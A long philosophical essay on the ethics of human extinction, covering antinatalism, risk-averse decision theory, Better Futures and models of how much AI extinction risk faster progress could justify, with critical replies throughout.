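Benatar is an antinatalist, someone who thinks it is wrong to have children. He also thinks it would be better if humans died out, and better if they did so sooner. In *Every Conceivable Harm*, he restates the asymmetry behind this view, which is that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, but the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. Someone who never exists avoids all pain and is deprived of no pleasure, so he concludes that never existing has an advantage over existing, while existing has no advantage over never existing. In support,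 he notes that we are sad about people suffering far away but not about the happy people who might have lived on an uninhabited island.

Mogensen argues that neutrality about happy lives does not support antinatalism, because something neutral may still offset something bad. Our lack of sadness about the empty island is also weak evidence, because even if we don't grieve for people who never existed, we may still think the world would be better with them in it.

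Roberts (2025), in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition*, points out that if the right choice is closely tied to the better outcome, antinatalists must consider it obligatory to choose extinction over survival, even if the extra people would have been happy and made nobody else worse off. Contractualists, by contrast, only permit humanity to end by not having children. If the better outcome always determined the right choice, the antinatalist reasoning might also seem to allow killing.

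Benatar rejects that step by distinguishing two ways for a species to die out. In "killing-extinction", something kills its members until none are left. In "dying-extinction", they live out their lives and nobody replaces them. People who exist usually have an interest in continuing to live, which people who never exist lack, so a life not worth starting may still be worth continuing. Killing people adds an early death to the other harms of their lives, and it is wrong without proper justification. Benatar can therefore condemn sudden killing without regretting the empty world that follows. He answers the claim that a world without moral agents would be worse by asking whether a world is also better for having six-legged animals, and better still for having seven-legged ones.

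In *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, Leak (2026) argues that Benatar can't treat early death and non-creation so differently. Benatar holds that death is bad for the person who dies because it deprives them of good things and because it annihilates them. But on Benatar's own account, even the best lives contain more bad than good, so Leak concludes that death would rarely be a deprivation overall. Leak tests the appeal to annihilation with Frances Kamm's Limbo Man, who would choose to spend part of his life in a coma, with no extra experiences, to postpone the end. Even he should prefer a slightly better life without the coma, although it ends sooner. Leak takes this to show that annihilation can't matter enough to reverse the verdict.

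Leak assesses the value of death and does not recommend any action. The argument also depends on Benatar's very bleak view of life, which most people reject for their own lives. The argument's conclusion is a good reason to doubt that view. Even someone who accepted the view would not be entitled to kill, because a person who wants to live has a right not to be killed, however poorly someone else rates their future. That right supports Benatar's limit more securely than the badness of death does.

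Torres reports in the Truthdig essay that most antinatalists, including Benatar, reject violence and want to persuade people by rational argument. But followers of efilism, a fringe movement with perhaps a few hundred adherents, would end all sentient life without anyone's consent if they could. Torres traces their position to negative utilitarianism, the theory that our only duty is to minimise suffering. Under this theory, a person's refusal does not matter in itself, which seems reason enough to reject the theory as a complete account of morality. People can care greatly about suffering and still think it wrong to kill to prevent it.

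### A later killing or an earlier choice

The date and the manner of extinction can favour opposite outcomes. Suppose people freely stop having children now, and the last person dies in about a century. Now suppose instead that humanity lives well for another 1,000 years, until someone kills the 8 billion people then alive. On the assumptions used so far, the longer history contains an extra 100 billion people, of whom 92 billion score 80 and the 8 billion victims score 40.

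| Theory of value | Earlier end by choice | Later end by killing | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 0.64 trillion | 8.32 trillion | Later |
| Critical-level, c = 20 | 0.48 trillion | 6.16 trillion | Later |
| Average, without the dead | 80 | 77.0 | Earlier |
| Average, with 100 billion dead at 30 | 33.7 | 54.4 | Later |
| Only people who exist in both outcomes | 0.64 trillion | 0.64 trillion | Tie |

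The tie is strange, because 8 billion murders seem to make no difference to the comparison. The victims exist in only one of the outcomes, so a theory that ignores such people ignores their murders too. Someone with the equivalence view can still say that the later extinction is by far the worse event. But that doesn't settle which history is worse, since the longer one also contains a thousand years of other people's lives. Frick's view favours the longer history because humanity survives longer, while Benatar would prefer the shorter one because 100 billion fewer people come into existence.

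Contractualism doesn't rank the two histories. It implies that the killers act wrongly, but that the people who stop having children do not. The ancestors who continue to have children don't act wrongly either, unless they could have prevented the massacre. Benatar would agree about the killers but would say that these ancestors also act wrongly by having children.

A utilitarian who thinks that we must always produce the greatest total reaches a much less plausible verdict. If humanity could otherwise have lasted a million years, stopping now loses 8,000 trillion units, while the massacre a thousand years later loses about 7,992 trillion. Humanity's free choice to have no more children is therefore slightly worse than the murder of 8 billion people. Someone can reject this verdict and still accept the total view of good outcomes if they add that people have a right not to be killed. They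 can then hope for the longer history while thinking that the only wrong in either history is the killing that ends the longer one.

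## Whether a long future would be good, and how caution changes the answer

A later end adds welfare only if the extra lives are good on balance, and the example has so far assumed that they are. If the 100 trillion future people in the late end had an average welfare of −1 instead of 80, the late end would be 100 trillion units worse than the childless end on the total view.

A small share of terrible lives could tip that balance if they are bad enough. If good lives score 80 and bad ones −80, the extra lives break even when half of them are bad. If the bad ones score −800, they break even when one in eleven is bad, and at −8,000, when about one in a hundred is. So we need to know how bad lives can get as well as how common bad ones will be.

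### What would make the future good or bad

Optimists usually argue from the past. Average human well-being has risen greatly over the last thousand years, and Pettigrew notes that many longtermists expect this rise to continue. Longtermists think the most urgent priorities are to ensure that humanity has a long future and to improve the lives in it.

The trend looks different once animals are counted. Factory farms did not exist in 1900, and by 2025 more than 70 billion land animals were dying in them. In *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that the suffering of farmed animals may cancel most or all of the gains in human well-being. The world may then be no better overall than it was centuries ago. How far this is right depends on how a chicken's suffering compares with a person's happiness, which nobody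 can reliably measure.

Past moral progress offers only limited reassurance. Forethought's sequel, *Convergence and Compromise*, points out that much of it happened because mistreated people protested, went on strike and argued for their own rights. Chickens can't do this, and conscious digital minds might not either if their makers designed them never to complain. These minds could eventually far outnumber us. Many people who worry about "s-risks", or risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, are thinking of such minds.

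MacAskill's main argument for optimism, in *What We Owe the Future*, is that people often want good things such as happiness, friendship and knowledge for their own sake, both for themselves and for others, while hardly anyone wants suffering for its own sake. Most bad things are side effects of pursuing something else, so as people become richer and more capable, they should produce more of what is good and avoid more of the side effects.

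There is good reason to think that the best possible future is likelier than the worst, because somebody might aim at the best one. This reasoning applies less to the futures in between, since side effects can be enormous. Factory farming, for example, is a side effect of wanting cheap meat. MacAskill also thinks that the worst possible world would be much worse than the best would be good. If so, misery could cancel out bliss even if it were less likely.

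Threats are an exception to the claim about motives. Forethought imagines that Bob cares about animals and Alice doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat animals unless Bob gives her some of his resources. If he refuses and she carries out the threat, she deliberately causes suffering because Bob minds it, even though she isn't cruel. In a future where powerful groups bargain over whole planets, even a few such threats could destroy much of what was gained.

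If humans were driven extinct by a disease that affected no other species, wild animals would survive. If most of them have bad lives, their suffering would continue without the one species that might someday relieve it. Another intelligent species might also evolve and repeat our mistakes. But wild animals matter less to the comparison if our descendants leave the Earth. The Sun gives off about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, so a civilisation that used even a little of the rest could support far more minds than the wilderness does. Whether the future was good would then depend mostly on whether those minds had good lives.

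This evidence makes it reasonable to expect that most future humans would be glad to be alive. Total wellbeing is much harder to predict with confidence once it includes animals and digital minds.

### Giving priority to suffering

Suffering-focused views hold that preventing suffering matters more than creating happiness. The mildest of them give suffering extra weight. Suppose again that one in a thousand of the 100 trillion lives scores −40 and the rest score 80. Counting suffering ten times as much as happiness would barely change the result. The late end would stop being better than the childless end only if suffering counted about 2,000 times as much. On a lexical view, no amount of happiness can make up for extreme suffering, so a single life of torture would be enough to stop the late end from being better.

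Lexical views are supported by the intuition that no number of people enjoying themselves could justify a child's torture. They also avoid negative utilitarianism's implication that it would be better to end a flourishing world painlessly than to let someone in it suffer a pinprick. But they need a threshold, which means that enough happiness can outweigh a pain just below it while no amount can outweigh a pain just above it, even though the two pains feel almost the same. Some defenders reply that extreme suffering deserves priority in practice even if we only suspect that it can't be outweighed. By that reasoning, any view that gives something infinite importance would determine our decisions, even if we only suspected it was true.

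A view can also become suffering-focused without giving suffering any extra weight. Suppose the value of good things levels off as they accumulate, and the badness of bad things does the same on a separate scale. In a vast civilisation, further good things would then add almost nothing, while the earliest bad things would still count in full. Forethought calculates that, on a natural version of this view, using one part in 10²² of all resources for bad things would remove more than half of the future's potential value. This result seems a better reason to doubt that goods and bads belong on separate scales than to be pessimistic about the future.

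Even someone who cares only about suffering need not want humanity to end soon. A war that could kill everyone could instead leave survivors in a brutal world. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, quote Bernard Williams's suggestion that anyone who really took in the suffering of every creature would annihilate the planet, and other planets like it. But humanity would have to survive for a long time before it could reach other planets.

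### Better futures or a better chance of survival

If the future could fall far short of what is possible, it may be more useful to improve it than to make it more likely. MacAskill defends this idea in a 2025 series of essays called "Better Futures". The opening essay, Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025), multiplies two quantities:

V = S × F

S, or Surviving, is the chance that humanity avoids a near-term catastrophe that would leave the future with almost no value, such as extinction or permanent loss of control to AI. F, or Flourishing, is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids such a catastrophe, as a fraction of the value of the best feasible future.

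MacAskill's illustration sets S at 80% and F at 10%, so V is 8%. Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise V to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Making the future as good as possible would raise V to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Increasing F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk. If S were 99% and F 1%, perfecting the future would be worth 9,801 times as much as guaranteeing survival. In *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, MacAskill says his own estimate of the risk is a little below 20%.

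F could be 10% or lower even if the future seems very good. Forethought describes a "common-sense utopia" with 100 billion people at any time, all wonderfully happy and free, and hardly any animal suffering. This world might still fall far short of the best possible future because it is much too small or bans the most valuable experiences. In a simple model, the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each factor averages 0.5, so with five factors the expected product is 1/32, or about 3%. If value rises in proportion to resources, a perfect civilisation that filled only the Milky Way would achieve about one 20-billionth of what is possible, because about 20 billion galaxies are within reach.

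People might hit a narrow target by aiming at it. *Convergence and Compromise* argues that most people, even with superintelligent advisers, probably won't try to do whatever is in fact best, which philosophers call pursuing the good *de dicto*, instead of promoting particular things they already care about. It considers trade between groups with different values more promising, since people who care little about digital minds might agree to treat them well in return for something else. Forethought reports that these arguments raised MacAskill's estimate of F from under 1% to between 5% and 10%.

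On this scale, a future is worth 10% if it is exactly as good as a gamble with a 10% chance of the best feasible future and a 90% chance of extinction. So anyone who values common-sense utopia at 10% has to prefer an 11% chance of the best feasible future, with extinction otherwise, to the certainty of utopia, and very few people would. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) grants that, by common-sense intuitions, no future is so good that a 0.1% chance of it, with a 99.9% risk of painless extinction, would justify giving up a guaranteed utopia. Perhaps utopia is worth far more than 10%. Or perhaps people are right to be more cautious than this way of measuring value allows, in which case they can't use these figures to decide what to do. Moorhouse adds in the *Better Futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* that a future worth a tiny fraction of the best one need not be barren,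 and could be our own world with all the harm removed.

The 2026 essay also gives a case in which protecting survival is a mistake. A strong world government would reduce the risk of extinction from bioterrorism from 1% to 0%, but would make all later civilisation 5% less valuable. With the government, the expected value of the future is 95% of what it could have been, compared with 99% without it. Following Bostrom's rule of thumb, to maximise the chance of avoiding existential catastrophe, would mean choosing the government. The rule would be reliable if every future were either excellent or nearly worthless. The essay calls this implausible, since the world under a permanent dictator could be almost anything from terrible to excellent.

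MacAskill considers tractability the strongest objection to the series, and claims only that Flourishing and Surviving are roughly equal priorities. The factor of 36 compares solving each problem completely, which nobody can do. With the illustrative numbers, raising S by one percentage point adds 0.1 points to V, while raising F by one point adds 0.8. Work on survival is therefore the better choice if raising S by a point is more than eight times as easy as raising F by a point.

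The case for flourishing also relies on the claim that it is neglected. According to a contribution to the *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, Americans would together pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1 percentage point risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone in the country. Nobody would pay anything like that to prevent a subtle moral mistake in the year 5000. One could object that later generations can deal with such mistakes. A reply in Forethought's newsletter is that this objection is overstated, and that it matters only if the work being less urgent means somebody will eventually do it.

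The post *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* makes two objections that are harder to answer. The first is that the essays give good evidence that events this century could permanently shape the future, but no evidence that we can predict in which direction. For example, a treaty on space settlement might prevent a better one that superintelligent AI could later help to write. The second is that the model of multiplied factors leaves out futures that are worse than nothing. Suppose, if we survive, there is a 90% chance of a future worth 15% and a 10% chance of one worth −200%. F is then −6.5%, so raising S does harm, while raising F still does good. MacAskill says s-risks might be the top priority on some values, but he mostly leaves them aside. Including them strengthens the case for improving the future, if we can tell what would improve it.

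### How caution can favour extinction

Suppose that a long future has a 60% chance of being worth +100 and a 40% chance of being worth −100, while extinction is worth 0. The expected utility of continuing is

0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × (−100) = +20

so continuing seems better. But someone might reasonably care more about avoiding the bad result than about getting the good one. Rank-dependent utility allows for this by making an outcome's weight depend on where it ranks as well as on how likely it is. If we list the possible outcomes from the worst, u₁, to the best, uₙ, the value of the gamble is

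u₁ + R(P₂)(u₂ − u₁) + R(P₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

Here P₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, P₃ the probability of getting at least u₃, and so on. We begin with the worst outcome and add each possible improvement, multiplied by its adjusted probability. R is a function that rises from 0 to 1 and represents someone's attitude to risk. If R leaves probabilities as they are, the result is ordinary expected utility. If it squares them, the person is risk-averse, and the long future is worth

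−100 + 0.36 × 200 = −28

Extinction now ranks higher. Continuing would be better only if the chance of the good future exceeded about 71%, because 0.71² is about one half.

To show that such caution can be rational, Pettigrew describes Sheila, a birdwatcher who gets the same pleasure from every new species. She can visit one reserve where she is certain to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The second has the higher expected utility, 50, but it seems sensible for her to choose the first to avoid risking a wasted trip, even though she would enjoy the last fifty birds as much as the others.

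Pettigrew then imagines two charities. The Happy Future Fund can lower the chance of extinction within a century by one in 100,000, and the Quiet End Foundation, which works towards a peaceful, painless end to humanity, can raise it by the same amount. In each case, the chances of all the other futures rise or fall in proportion. One unit of utility is a year of extraordinarily happy human life. The last column shows the weight each future gets in the status quo if R raises probabilities to the power of 1.5, which is milder than squaring them.

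| Future | Utility | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | About 1 in 32 million |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinct within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | About 1 in 6.7 million |

In terms of expected utility, a donation to the Happy Future Fund is worth about a billion extraordinarily happy years, while saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness would add about 7,000 ordinary ones. But someone with this attitude to risk gives the miserable future almost five times as much weight as the happy one, although the miserable future is a hundred times less likely. They would therefore rank donating to the Quiet End Foundation first, doing nothing second, and donating to the Happy Future Fund last.

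Pettigrew's argument has four premises:

1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory recommends, given some attitudes of your own and some that morality supplies.
2. The correct theory is risk-weighted expected utility, the philosopher Lara Buchak's version of rank-dependent utility.
3. Morality supplies the utilities, and you supply the probabilities and a reasonable attitude to risk.
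4. With the probabilities and utilities we now have, a moderately risk-averse person does best by supporting the Quiet End Foundation.

Such a person therefore ought to support it. Pettigrew considers the reply that humanity's existence has value of its own, as Frick holds. He answers that we value humans for what they can do, such as making art and caring for one another, and that in the miserable future they never do these things. He concedes that art and science might add enough value to the happy future to change his conclusion, though at a power of 1.5 they would have to make that future about two and a half times as good.

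### Whose caution should count

The argument so far requires only cautious people to support the Quiet End Foundation. Pettigrew extends the conclusion to everyone by changing the third premise. In his example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous stretch. If the leader falls, she will drag the others down and injure them badly. All eight agree on how good reaching the summit would be and how bad injury would be, but three are more cautious and would turn back, while five would go on. The leader has no time to ask them. Pettigrew thinks she should turn back, which suggests that when we risk harming others, we should give extra weight to the preferences of the more cautious among them.

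Buchak's own, stricter principle is that if we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose for them as if they were as cautious as anyone can reasonably be. Pettigrew thinks this goes too far, because a government can be justified in building nuclear power stations even if a few reasonable people find the risk unacceptable. He would combine the attitudes of everyone affected and give more weight to the cautious ones. Since most people are risk-averse and their descendants probably will be too, even a daring philanthropist may have to act cautiously on their behalf.

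Pettigrew presents the result as a challenge to longtermists, who say that we must maximise expected value. He doesn't ask anyone to donate to such a foundation. He expects many readers to treat the result as a reason to reject their theory of value or their consequentialism, but he is undecided about what to conclude.

One of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's three replies is that we usually have little reason to adopt other people's attitudes to risk. If these attitudes merely express how people like to pursue their goals, we can infer little from them about what is good for those people. A simpler explanation of the climbing case is that the leader shouldn't expose others to a serious danger they haven't agreed to. This also explains why a surgeon may perform a risky but promising operation on a consenting patient without first finding out how cautious the patient is.

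Another reply starts from the non-identity problem. Suppose you could have a child in your turbulent twenties. The child would be cautious and have an even chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life. Or you could wait until your settled thirties and have a different child, who would love risk but would certainly have a satisfactory life. If we judge your choice by the attitude to risk of the child you have, you should have had the other child in either case. We could instead judge each option by the attitudes it would produce. But then parents might have to raise a child in a slightly worse place because growing up there would make the child more willing to gamble.

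Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also argue that hastening extinction is a poor way to avoid a miserable future. They think it would be better to work against permanent totalitarianism, factory farming and war, because replacing a chance of misery with a chance of a good future is better than replacing it with a chance of extinction, whatever one's attitude to risk. People are very unlikely to stop having children voluntarily, and more realistic ways of hastening extinction, such as weapons or reckless AI development, might leave survivors in the kind of world that cautious people want to avoid.

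### Which premise gives way

The fourth premise is the weakest. It holds only if the Quiet End Foundation can bring about a quiet end to humanity and if nobody can do more to prevent misery directly. Pettigrew's own calculations support this criticism. If both charities also make the better futures more likely, given that humanity survives, the Happy Future Fund soon becomes the better choice at a power of 1.5, though more cautious people may still favour extinction.

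The premise also depends on how unlikely the happy future is. Raising probabilities to the power of 1.5 gives the miserable future a weight of 1.5 times its probability, but gives the happy future a weight of only about 1/316 of its probability. Most of the result therefore comes from nearly ignoring a small chance of something wonderful. If the happy future had a chance of one in 1,000 and the miserable one a chance of one in 100,000, the odds between them would still be 100 to 1, but the Happy Future Fund would win. Pettigrew shows that his conclusion survives large changes in the risk of extinction, but it wouldn't survive this change in the chances of the happy and miserable futures.

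The extended version of the third premise is doubtful too, mainly because the duty not to impose serious dangers explains the climbing case better. The non-identity cases are less damaging to it, because if every population we might create would be cautious enough to favour the same choice, it wouldn't matter whose attitudes we used. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think it unlikely that every population would be that cautious, and Pettigrew gives little evidence about people who might live in a billion years.

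The second premise is plausible for Sheila's holiday but leads to strange results for humanity. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh imagine two inhabited planets, ours and another. On each, civilisation has a 70% chance of becoming a utopia worth +100 and a 30% chance of becoming a dystopia worth −100. With squared probabilities, the gamble on one planet is worth −2, so a cautious person would rather have both planets empty. If we die out now, the other planet's gamble remains, worth −2. If we wait, there is an even chance that we will be able to end civilisation there as well, leaving two empty planets worth 0. Waiting would lead to either the same gamble or something better, yet its value under the theory is −15.5, because the possible outcome of 0 reduces the weight on utopia more than the weight on dystopia.

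This doesn't prove that caution about humanity's future is irrational. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh acknowledge that if we could choose only between earlier and later extinction, the earlier might still be better. Someone who squares probabilities and believes that a long future has a 40% chance of being terrible can consistently rank extinction through childlessness above it. But the same person should prefer the long future if something could raise the chance of a good one from 60% to 72%, so they would have to rule out such an improvement before choosing extinction.

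## How much extinction risk faster progress could justify

A cautious person might give up humanity's long future to avoid a miserable one, while others might risk that future to save themselves. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease or old age. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field, might cure both, or it might kill everyone. Building it sooner could let more of the people alive today benefit, but would leave less time to make it safe.

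### The cost of delay on the total view

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, estimates the loss from delaying space settlement if every possible happy life counts. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains roughly 10¹³ stars. If 10 billion people could live around each star, every second of delay would lose more than 10 trillion potential lives. If computers powered by those stars simulated people instead, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives per second.

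A total utilitarian might therefore want technology to advance as fast as possible. Bostrom concludes that safety matters far more, because galaxies last for billions of years, while our choices could realistically delay settlement only by years or decades. Suppose the settled future would last T years and each year would be equally valuable. Lowering the risk of never getting there by one percentage point gains 0.01 × T years on average, so it is worth a delay of up to

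d = 0.01 × T

If T is a billion years, one percentage point is worth 10 million years of delay. Bostrom gives the figure as over 10 million.

Reducing extinction risk by one percentage point justifies less delay if the future is shorter. It justifies a delay of up to 10,000 years if humanity would last a million years, but only four years if Thorstad is right that a constant risk of 20% per century leaves us an expected four centuries. On any of these figures, a total utilitarian should still accept some delay for a modest gain in safety. According to the reference entry *Astronomical waste*, writers often use that term for the loss if humanity never spreads into space, but Bostrom used it in his paper for the loss caused by delay.

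Bostrom also considered a person-affecting view. On this view, if nobody alive today will live to see the stars settled, sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of us, which makes it a disaster on the scale of world poverty or disease. But if new medicine might keep some of us alive until then, we have a great deal to gain. Speed then matters as well as safety, because the medicine has to arrive before we die.

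### A calculation for people alive today

Suppose that someone has 40 years left and could have 1,000 if a new technology works. If it fails, everyone dies at once. Using it gives this person a longer expected life if the risk x satisfies

(1 − x) × 1,000 > 40

which means any risk below 96%.

This result assumes that the choice is between using the technology now and never using it, that success is certain to benefit this person, that every extra year is worth as much as the last, and that only the person's own lifespan matters. The table shows results with some of these assumptions changed.

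| Assumption | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|
| Original case | 96% |
| Success gives 60 years instead of 1,000 | 33% |
| Success has only a 10% chance of extending this person's life | 71% |
| The person has a 50% chance of living 1,000 years anyway | 48% |
| The value of a life grows with the square root of the years left | 80% |
| Each year counts about 3% less than the one before | About 30% |
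| The same discounting, with a 10% chance that success extends this person's life | About 4% |

The last row shows how much the argument depends on the benefit being both enormous and likely. Someone who is somewhat impatient and doubts that the cures will reach them in time has little reason to take the risk. The calculation also treats failure as no worse than death. If a hostile AI might keep people alive in misery, the acceptable risk is lower still.

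### Bostrom's model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares launching superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, and rejects the comparison with Russian roulette. He considers only existing people. If success gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they would live about another 1,400 years on average, so launching now would increase their life expectancy at any extinction risk below 97%.

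But a patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Bostrom therefore assumes that safety work reduces the risk over time. Let m₀ be the annual death rate before launch, set at 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400. The risk starts at p₀ and falls continuously at rate r. The expected remaining years of life if launch happens at time t are

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t)) / m₀ + e^(−m₀t) × (1 − p₀e^(−rt)) / m₁

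The first part is the time people can expect to live before launch. The second is their chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch goes well and by the 1,400 years they would gain. The best time to launch is

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

or immediately if this is negative. The table gives some of Bostrom's results, with a last column worked out from his formula.

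| Yearly fall in risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 99% | Risk left after the best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14.3 years | 35.5 years | 69% |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years | 15.9 years | 19% |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years | 4.9 years | 3% |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years | 2.0 years | 1% |

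Each year, the risk falls by a percentage of what remains, so a 10% fall takes a 20% risk down to 18%. Waiting that year would lower the risk by about two percentage points, but 2.5% of people would die in the meantime. This is why the best wait in the model is only eight months, after which the risk of killing everyone would still be about 19%.

In Bostrom's basic model, it is best to launch now if the risk starts at 50% and falls by 1% a year. Adding complications changes the result. If people discount future years at 3%, they should wait 29 years. If life after launch would also be twice as good, they should launch now, and if extra years also become gradually less valuable to them, they should wait 4.4 years. Bostrom warns that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and these large changes in the result are a good reason to take the warning seriously.

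Another version of the model assumes that safety work goes fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In one scenario, where the technology is five years away and the starting risk is 50%, the best plan is to pause for 1.3 years once the technology exists. Skipping the five years before that would also be better, if it were possible. Bostrom sums up this strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He adds that a badly designed pause could push the work into military or secret projects, or turn into a permanent ban. However, he thinks it might make sense to wait as long as 50 years if medicine could soon slow ageing without superintelligence.

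Bostrom's model makes the case for speed look much stronger than it is by using a simplified death rate of 1/40, or 2.5% of people a year. The actual rate is about 0.8% a year, or 170,000 deaths a day. The average person has about 40 years left, but most deaths come late in life, so fewer people would die during a short delay than the model implies. If the starting risk is 20% and falls by 10% a year, using a death rate of 0.8% increases the best wait under Bostrom's formula from eight months to about 11 years. The wait would be slightly shorter if the calculation included people getting older in the meantime.

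Even people who care about all future generations shouldn't delay AGI forever, because something else might kill humanity first. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, weighs the risk of launching AGI against these other dangers and finds that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational. On such a model, we should wait until another year of safety work would reduce the launch risk by less than the other dangers add. The next table compares the three calculations for a launch risk that falls by 10% a year, with other dangers set at 0.1% a year for illustration.

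| Who counts, and what a year of waiting costs | Wait if the risk starts at 10% | Wait if it starts at 20% | Risk left after the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing people, 2.5% die | None | 8 months | 19% |
| Existing people, 0.8% die | 4.5 years | 11 years | 6% |
| All future people, 0.1% chance of extinction from another cause | 22 years | 29 years | 1% |

Some AI researchers estimate starting risks of this size. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance of human extinction within a decade at over 10%. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has estimated a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction.

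### Barnett's argument against delay

Barnett (2026), in *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, defends faster progress mainly because of what it could do for the billions of people alive today. He has also argued that the usual case for delay doesn't follow from concern for those people, nor obviously from utilitarianism. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. The usual case holds that extinction would destroy nearly all future value, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth a long delay.
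2. That is true of an asteroid, but AIs that killed us might go on to build a civilisation of their own, and it might contain as much well-being as ours would have.
3. So a total utilitarian needs evidence that a future run by AIs would be worse, and advocates of delay rarely provide any.
4. People alive today would lose their lives if AI killed everyone, but many of them will also die if delay postpones new medicine.
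5. If the risk is fairly low, speed is therefore better for them, and the usual case must rest on a preference for the human species as such.

He had already argued in *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs* that delay is clearly beneficial on only one of three moral perspectives, one he finds uncompelling. Whether AIs could replace the value humanity would have created is a question about successors, but the fourth and fifth steps can be tested here.

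Barnett imagines that a ten-year pause in AI development would reduce the risk of extinction from 2% to 1%. About 680 million people, or 8.3% of the world's population, would die during the pause. If AI could have saved them all, the pause would harm existing people far more than it helped them. The arithmetic is right, but the conclusion depends on how much a pause would reduce the risk. A pause breaks even if it lowers the risk by about 0.8 percentage points a year, or by 0.4 points if there is only a 50% chance that AI would have saved those who die. One of Barnett's critics accepted a threshold of about one point a year for someone who gives no weight to future lives, but expected a pause to lower the risk by more than that.

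Barnett is right that concern for existing people doesn't automatically favour delay, but it doesn't automatically favour speed either. Someone who thinks the risk of extinction is 20%, and that a few years of work could halve it, should support that delay for the sake of people alive today.

### What existing people want

The fifth step also leaves out any desire existing people may have for humanity to survive. In a comment on the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Jan Kulveit objects that the model counts only the length and quality of people's lives. People may also want their children to live happily, the world not to end, and life to remain understandable to them.

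Bostrom answers the point about children by noting that people also love their parents and grandparents. A grandmother might accept a delay for her grandson's sake, while he might want to hurry for hers, so the two concerns roughly cancel out. That is plausible for living relatives, but it doesn't apply to the wish that humanity should continue, because hardly anyone has an opposite wish to balance it. Bostrom replied to Kulveit that this wish belongs in a separate analysis of extinction risk. But people are worse off if they lose something they want, so a person-affecting calculation should include this wish.

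Wanting humanity to survive barely changes the choice between taking the gamble now and never taking it. If someone cares as much about humanity's survival as about their own remaining 40 years, the gamble is worth (1 − x) × 1,040 and refusing it is worth 80, so they should still accept any risk up to 92%. But this concern can change the timing a great deal. A reader reran Bostrom's model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With a starting risk of 20% that falls by 10% a year, they would wait 11 years instead of eight months. They would still expect to live about 1,008 more years, compared with 1,120 if they cared only about themselves.

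Barnett doubts that most people care this much, since they save little for distant generations and are having fewer children. But no family's savings could noticeably affect whether humanity survives, so this behaviour is weak evidence of what people would choose if their decision could affect it. The surveys by Schubert, Coleman and their colleagues are more informative, but none of the participants had to weigh extinction against centuries of extra life.

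Another commenter points out that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have gambled too. Suppose medieval alchemists had found an elixir with a 5% chance of making everyone live for 1,000 years and a 95% chance of killing them all. People with 40 years left would have gained expected life by taking it, and none of us would exist. On a strict person-affecting view, there is nothing wrong with that, which is a reason to doubt that the view covers all of morality.

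### Who may take the risk

In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Olle Häggström complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, which patients normally give before risky surgery. He grants that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, but he wants at least a solid majority of the world's population to approve before anyone builds superintelligence. In the online discussion, Bostrom answers that analysing a decision is separate from saying who should make it, and that the analysis can help a patient choose.

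That is a fair defence of the calculation, but it doesn't justify acting on it without asking the patients. Their interests also differ. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch than the young and comfortable, and he suggests giving extra weight to the worse off, which favours an earlier date. But a healthy 20-year-old who would prefer to wait isn't selfish for refusing to risk death for someone else's cure. Even a majority vote can't fully answer this objection, because other people's votes don't waive a person's right not to be killed, and children can't vote.

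Another commenter tests the calculation with a case in which some people survive. Bostrom notes that the risk in his model could also stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. The simplest version therefore scores a 97% chance of killing everyone the same as killing 97% of people so that the other 3% can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everybody would condemn the second plan, even though it leaves survivors who could have descendants. Bostrom replies that the simple version shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that killing people in a lottery may differ morally from allowing technology to progress. That moral distinction is real, but it does little to excuse a developer who goes ahead with a launch while believing it will probably kill everyone.

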